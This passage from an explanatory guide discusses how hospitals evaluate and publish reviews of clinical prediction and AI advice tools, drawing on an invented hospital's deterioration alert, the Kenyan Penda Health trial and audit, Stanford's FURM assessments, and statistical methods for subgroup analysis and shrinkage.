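| Model and dates | Version 3.2, threshold 15%, first 12 months of live use |
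| Patients | 20,000 admissions to medical and surgical wards, 2,400 of them flagged. Excludes patients receiving only comfort care. Includes patients whose flags nobody answered |
| Baseline and comparison | The same wards in the 12 months before, and a sister hospital that ran the model unseen in both years |
| Results | Main outcome: 782 sudden declines, 18 fewer than the year before (95% confidence interval 94 fewer to 58 more). Deaths among flagged patients: 0.7 percentage points lower after subtracting the sister hospital's change (3.2 lower to 1.8 higher). Examined within 30 minutes: 10 points higher (7 to 13 higher) |
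| Clinicians' responses | In a random sample of 200 flags, doctors acted on 75% of warranted flags and 60% of unwarranted ones. Nobody answered 240 flags (10%) |
| Harms | About 12 patients harmed by needless treatment (a calculation, not a count). Staff responded to earlier warning signs in 27 of 50 unflagged patients who declined, compared with 35 of 50 in the silent run (too few to tell) |
| Cost | 840 hours of staff time, plus the license and the connection to the record system |
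| Changes during the year | From month four, doctors could silence the phone alert for six hours for patients already under treatment. The sister hospital replaced the planned comparison wards before anyone saw the outcomes |
| Decision | Continue for six months and join a ten-hospital trial. Repeat the panel review, and withdraw the model if doctors still act on unwarranted flags almost as often as on warranted ones |

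The hospital should state its conclusion plainly above the table, such as "Doctors now reach flagged patients sooner. We do not know whether fewer patients decline or die." A project team that wanted to please the board could instead open with the 36 fewer deaths among flagged patients and leave out the comparison with the sister hospital.

The version and dates matter because a review can be out of date by the time it is published. The Kenyan clinics' safety audit covered advice from July to September 2024 and was published in March 2026. By then the clinics had moved to a newer version.

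The hospital should also account for every patient it leaves out. In their report of the Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues say they excluded 254 visits from the main analysis because the wrong clinician may have seen the patient or had access to the software. They seem to contradict this when describing their methods, where they keep such visits in the main analysis. Readers can spot the problem only because the report gives the number of patients lost at each step.

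Costs are easy to understate. In the safety audit, Agweyu and colleagues put the cost of running the language model at half a cent per visit, but note that this excludes engineering, storage, security and monitoring. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of more than $200,000 for building a single model into a hospital's daily work. If the invented hospital paid $200,000 and prevented 18 declines in the first year, that year would cost about $11,000 per prevented decline, excluding staff time.

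### Where the model helps and where it does not

An average for the whole hospital can hide a ward where the model is useless, so the review should give results by ward, site, patient group and time of day, with the number of patients and the uncertainty for each. It should also show how often staff used the advice in each place. In September 2024, clinicians at one Kenyan clinic used the software in 81% of visits, while those at another used it in 41%. A clinic with low use may show no benefit because staff are not opening the software, even if the model works well.

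Some of a model's weaknesses appear only when a hospital checks its predictions on unusual days. Noori and colleagues found that the New York model for missed appointments predicted less well during severe weather.

But testing many groups produces false findings, just as testing many outcomes does. Suppose the advice has the same effect on everyone, and the hospital tests four groups of wards, three shifts, three age groups and two sexes. That makes 12 separate tests, each with a one in 20 chance of a false finding:

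*1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46*

The hospital would have a 46% chance of at least one false finding if the tests were independent. The true figure is somewhat lower because the same patients appear in several groupings. The Kenyan trial may contain a false finding of this kind. Agweyu and colleagues compared at least eight results for prescribing and for selected conditions, without correcting for the number of tests. One was statistically significant: clinicians with the advice classified fewer patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes. The researchers suggest that the software had already recognized some of these patients as having diabetes. That is plausible, but eight independent tests would produce at least one statistically significant result by chance about a third of the time.

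A common mistake is to test each group separately and then compare the verdicts. Suppose two wards at the invented hospital each had 120 flagged patients a year. The share examined within 30 minutes rose by 14 percentage points on ward A (95% confidence interval 2 to 26) and by 8 points on ward B (−5 to 21). The first result is significant and the second is not, so the project team might conclude that the advice works only on ward A. The right test is of the difference between the two:

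*z = (d₁ − d₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)*

Here *d* is each ward's improvement and *SE* is its standard error, about 6.4 points for each ward. The result is 6 / 9.05, or 0.66, far below the 1.96 needed for significance. If the advice worked equally well on both wards, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time.

For more than two groups, one test can cover the whole grouping:

*Q = sum of (dᵢ − average)² / SEᵢ²*

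If 20 wards differ only by chance, *Q* should be around 19, and it exceeds 30 only one time in 20. Testing each grouping once reduces the 12 tests to four. If the hospital also uses a significance level of 1.25% for each test instead of 5%, the chance of any false finding falls to about 5%. The hospital should name the groupings in the protocol and label any others as ideas to test later.

### Estimates for small wards and clinics

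Even when wards do differ, the best and worst results usually exaggerate the differences, because those wards tend to have had good or bad luck as well. The hospital can correct for this by moving each ward's result towards the average, which statisticians call shrinkage:

*adjusted result = average + B × (ward's result − average), where B = τ² / (τ² + SE²)*

The symbol τ is the standard deviation of the wards' true effects. Suppose the average improvement across the 20 wards is 10 points and the wards' results have a standard deviation of 8 points, or a variance of 64. Chance accounts for about 41 of that (the square of 6.4), which leaves 23 for real differences, so τ is about five points and *B* is 23/64, or 0.36. A ward that improved by 24 points then gets an adjusted improvement of 15, and a ward where the share fell by 4 points gets one of 5. On a ward with only 30 flagged patients,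 the variance due to chance is four times as large, and an improvement of 24 points shrinks to about 12.

The review should show each ward's raw and shrunken figures. The shrunken figure is the better estimate when nobody knows why a ward stands out, but it can hide a real fault on a small ward. If the team finds that a ward's monitors never sent blood pressures to the model, the results of 19 wards with working monitors are no basis for estimating that ward's results.

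We can learn little from a single site's results. The Kenyan trial had 196 treatment failures across 16 facilities, an average of about 12 each. One clinic, Kawangware, had 329 patients with the advice and 24 without it. At a failure rate of 2%, we would expect fewer than one failure among those 24. Testing each facility separately would also have given a 56% chance of at least one false finding.

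Agweyu and colleagues instead analyzed all the facilities together in a multilevel model, which shrinks each facility's estimate towards the average. The pooled odds ratio was 0.76, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) of 0.50 to 1.12. The estimates for 14 of the 16 facilities suggested fewer failures with the advice.

This is weaker support than 14 separate successes, because the model pulls each facility's estimate toward the average. The variation between facilities, τ, was 0.22 on the logarithmic scale. By a rough calculation, a facility with six failures in each group keeps only about 13% of its own deviation from the average. If its own data gave an odds ratio of 1.5, which suggests harm, its adjusted estimate would be about 0.83, which suggests benefit. Most adjusted estimates would therefore suggest benefit, as the average does, even if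 the facilities' own results were mixed.

Agweyu and colleagues describe the variation between facilities as low, but their interval for τ, which measures that variation, runs from 0.01 to 0.67. If τ is 0.01, the advice works almost equally well everywhere, but if it is 0.67, the odds ratio could be 0.2 at one facility and 2.8 at another. The trial found no evidence that the clinics differ, but it had too few failures to show that they are alike. A manager of one of these clinics should therefore use the pooled result for planning rather than the clinic's own.

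### Which reporting guideline to follow

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what readers need in order to judge a study. Four of them fit the stages of introducing a model.

| What the hospital did | Guideline | What it asks the hospital to report |
|---|---|---|
| Tested predictions against outcomes, as in a silent run | TRIPOD+AI | Patients, inputs, missing data and how well the model predicted |
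| Showed the advice to a few clinicians for the first time | DECIDE-AI | How people used the advice, what went wrong and what changed |
| Compared care before and after a whole program began | SQUIRE | Local conditions, how the program developed and unintended effects |
| Ran a randomized trial | CONSORT-AI | Model version, handling of inputs, how people used the output, and errors |

The invented hospital's yearly review is mainly a SQUIRE report, because the hospital introduced training, staffing and a sign-off along with the software. The hospital can take the questions about how clinicians use the software from DECIDE-AI. A trial that randomizes clinicians or wards also needs the CONSORT extension for cluster trials, which Agweyu and colleagues used together with CONSORT-AI.

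A study can follow a reporting guideline and still be unsound, since a hospital can describe an unfair comparison in full detail. But many trials don't even follow one. In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) reviewed 86 randomized trials and found that only 12 of the 63 published since the start of 2021 cited CONSORT-AI. Noori and colleagues say the AI guidelines don't cover the continuous monitoring of a model in use, so a hospital has to write its own list for that part of the review.

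### What the Kenyan clinics disclosed

Penda Health (the clinic network in the Kenyan trial) and its research partners published two studies of the software's first version. Both describe care in 2024, before the trial began. They came out in February and March 2026, after the trial had finished enrolling patients but before its results appeared.

In their safety audit of 1,469 visits, Agweyu and colleagues disclosed individual errors as well as the harmful recommendations and uneven clinician response described earlier. The model interpreted "FGC", a clinician's shorthand for "fair general condition", as female genital circumcision. It also flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal, although that is unremarkable at Nairobi's altitude. These examples help other clinics more than the overall rate of invented or inaccurate content (3.4%) does, because clinics can test their own software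 for the same mistakes.

The audit also disclosed safety concerns unrelated to the AI, which reviewers raised about 547 (37%) of the clinicians' own initial notes. A clinic network has an obvious reason to keep such a figure private, but readers need it to compare the risk from the software with the risk already present.

Penda's own quality team checked the follow-up records of patients whose advice was potentially harmful and found no injuries. This is only partly reassuring, because such advice appeared in the final notes of 67 patients, and finding no injuries among 67 is compatible with a true injury rate of about 4%.

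The second study covers how staff adopted the software. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, analyzed 258,106 visits and gathered the views of 42 staff. Use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians rated 31% of the model's responses, and 99.5% of those ratings were positive. They were more critical in interviews, where they reported slow or failed internet connections, suggestions of drugs that aren't sold in Kenya, and a cough syrup misidentified as an antibiotic.

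A hospital that relied only on ratings would have found almost nothing wrong with software whose advice reviewers judged harmful in 7.8% of the visits they examined. The uptake study shows a limit of the audit. Clinicians could choose between several kinds of answer, but the audit examined only the long one, called the comprehensive consult. Obong’o and colleagues report that it accounted for 15% of uses, while requests for a short summary accounted for 61%. We therefore can't tell from the audit how safe the answers were that clinicians read most often.

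One clinician in the uptake study credited the software with raising patients' satisfaction scores, which had gone up by about three points. The study had no comparison group. When the later trial surveyed 826 patients, satisfaction was the same with and without the advice.

The findings were published and also led to a change in the software. Obong’o and colleagues concluded that confident clinicians often didn't ask for advice that might have helped them, so the second version gave advice without clinicians having to request it.

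### Stanford's assessments and other hospital evaluations

Stanford Health Care assesses proposed AI tools before deploying them, in a process it calls FURM, for "fair, useful and reliable AI models". In the first stage, Callahan and colleagues define the problem, simulate how many patients would benefit given the staff available, project the costs and interview people about ethical concerns. In the second, they work out how to connect the tool, and in the third they plan a silent run, a live evaluation and monitoring. They published the outcome of their first six assessments.

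| Proposed use | Patients a year | Decision and main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Screening for blocked leg arteries | About 1,400 | Went ahead |
| Improving hospital documentation and billing codes | About 35,000 | Went ahead |
| Finding a serious kind of heart attack in the emergency department | About 150 | Did not advance: too few patients for the cost |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | About 700 | Did not advance: needed full-time nurses for few patients |
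| Detecting sepsis acquired in the hospital | About 2,700 | Had not advanced: projected cost of missed cases too high without outside funding |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries from existing scans | About 5,800 | Had not advanced: no reason published |

Few hospitals publish the proposals they turn down. Publishing them requires no patient records and could save another hospital months of work. But these assessments are forecasts, and only one of the six uses had gone through the second and third stages. Turning down the sepsis model on financial grounds also doesn't show that it would have failed patients. Evidence on outcomes at Stanford has to come from separate studies, such as the evaluation of its deterioration alert.

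When Callahan and colleagues were writing, Stanford required an assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment. *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a later filter that exempts minor uses, such as transcribing a video meeting. The exemption is sensible because the team could complete only about one assessment a month.

The best-known unfavorable evaluation is Michigan Medicine's study of Epic's early sepsis model, described earlier. The model's positive predictive value was 12%, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. Michigan's researchers could discover this without knowing how the model worked, because they had its scores and their own patients' outcomes. Epic has since updated the model.

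Great Ormond Street Hospital in London likewise published its model's drop in accuracy on live admissions. A hospital can also report a mixed result in full, since choosing between a model and an existing score requires knowing the strengths and weaknesses of each. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that 60% of its model's red alerts were correct in live use, compared with 16% for NEWS2, the current version of the hand-calculated score. It also reports that NEWS2 found more of the patients who deteriorated.

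### Reasons for not publishing

A supplier may object that the review reveals trade secrets. The hospital's contract should already give it the right to publish. If it doesn't, the hospital can still ask the supplier which sentences are secret. Publishing the number of flags, the share that were correct and the time doctors spent on them reveals almost nothing about how the software works. Callahan and colleagues published a complete sample assessment with the confidential parts removed. Publishing without the product's name is better than not publishing, but other hospitals then can't tell whether the result applies to them.

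**Legal privilege.** The law lets hospitals keep some safety reviews out of court so that staff will speak openly about mistakes. In the United States, the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects certain material that hospitals prepare for a patient safety organization, and state laws protect many peer reviews. A hospital that puts its whole evaluation under these protections may be unable to publish any of it. It can avoid this by keeping two documents from the start. The protected one holds discussions of individual cases, and the other holds counts and comparisons drawn from the ordinary log and patient records, which the Act does not protect. A lawyer should approve the division before the first case review, because the material is hard to separate afterward.

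Removing names may not protect patients' privacy when groups are small. If the review reports that one patient who needed an interpreter died on a surgical ward in March, the family and the staff will know who it was. The hospital can combine small groups, give dates by quarter and leave out counts below about ten. These steps conflict with reporting every subgroup, so outside researchers may need supervised access to the full figures. Agweyu and colleagues did not publish the clinics' full records but promised to deposit the notes and the model's answers from the trial, with identifying details removed.

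A hospital may reasonably fear that its review will be used against it in court. The invented hospital's estimate of 12 harmed patients, for example, could help a lawyer argue that the hospital knew its software was dangerous, and careful wording can't remove that risk. But the log already exists, and a court may order the hospital to produce it even if there is no review. A hospital that found a problem and changed its practice is usually easier to defend than one that found it and did nothing, or avoided looking. If the panel identifies particular patients who were harmed, the hospital should tell them before it tells the public.

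**Judging one's own project.** The people who know most about the model often argued for buying it, and they choose which months to compare and how to describe an unclear result. In the review by Han and colleagues, 16 trials failed on their main outcome, but eight of those reported a significant improvement in a secondary one. An honest but enthusiastic author can easily give such a result the most space. Penda Health faced the same difficulty, since some of the safety audit's authors worked for it and its personnel department recruited the reviewers. The research team published the reviewers' ratings and the analysis code so others can check the work.

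Han and colleagues found that 70 of the 86 trials (81%) reported a favorable main result, and they consider publication bias likely. A rough calculation shows how unpublished failures could produce such a figure. Suppose half of all tools work and trials detect a real benefit 80% of the time. Out of 100 trials, about 41 would be favorable, including one by chance. If journals published all 41 but only ten of the other 59, about 80% of the published trials would be favorable.

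The high share could also reflect what the trials measured. More than half measured diagnostic yield or performance, such as how many polyps doctors found, which is easier to improve than survival. This may also explain the earlier finding, apparently from the same 86 trials, that nearly half of the tools did not improve patients' outcomes.

Internal reviews are even harder to count. El Arab and colleagues found 18 studies of AI after development, but they searched only for peer-reviewed work, so they would have missed a careful evaluation posted on a hospital's own website.

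### Registration, outside analysts and shared records

A hospital can address several of these problems by registering the evaluation before launch. It posts its dated protocol in a public registry, so anyone can later compare the planned outcome with the reported one. The Kenyan team registered its trial and published the protocol and analysis plan. A hospital that isn't running a trial can use a general research registry such as the Open Science Framework, which takes perhaps a day's work.

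Registering a study lets others see that its report is missing, but doesn't ensure the report gets published. In the earlier count of authorized AI devices in the US, nearly three times as many had registered trials as had peer-reviewed publications, though some of those trials may still be running. A hospital can make it harder to leave results unpublished by stating a publication date in the registration and naming the person responsible for meeting it.

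Outside analysts help most with the choices that affect the result. They should receive the protocol and the raw log, recalculate the main outcome and have the right to publish a disagreement. A university statistician might do this in a few weeks. If the invented hospital can't afford one, it can exchange data with its sister hospital, and each can analyze the other's results. This is a weaker check, because two hospitals under the same management may both want good results. Outside analysts can't repair poor data, such as a log that contains only "acknowledged" for every flag.

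A shared registry could combine many small reviews to produce more precise estimates. At the invented hospital, a year of data was enough to estimate the model's sensitivity in patients who need an interpreter to within 11 percentage points. Pooling data from ten such hospitals could narrow that to about three. The hospitals would have to submit their results in the same format, with the model version, threshold, definitions and numbers for each group, including groups with bad results.

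The closest effort is MedLog, a recording format that Noori and colleagues tested in New York, San Diego, Bern and Ho Chi Minh City. Each time someone uses a model, the software records nine kinds of information, including the model's version, its inputs and output, what happened to the patient and any feedback from staff. The four sites produced about 3.1 million records, more than nine in ten of them from New York. A common format lets hospitals pool their records, but it does not require them to share those records or to write down what they concluded from them.

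A registry that accepted only finished reviews would be biased towards good results, as journals are, because the hospitals that had them would be the most eager to contribute. Hospitals should therefore create the entry when they switch the model on and add the result later. If they withdraw the model after three months, the entry should stay in the registry, with the date of the withdrawal and the reason for it.
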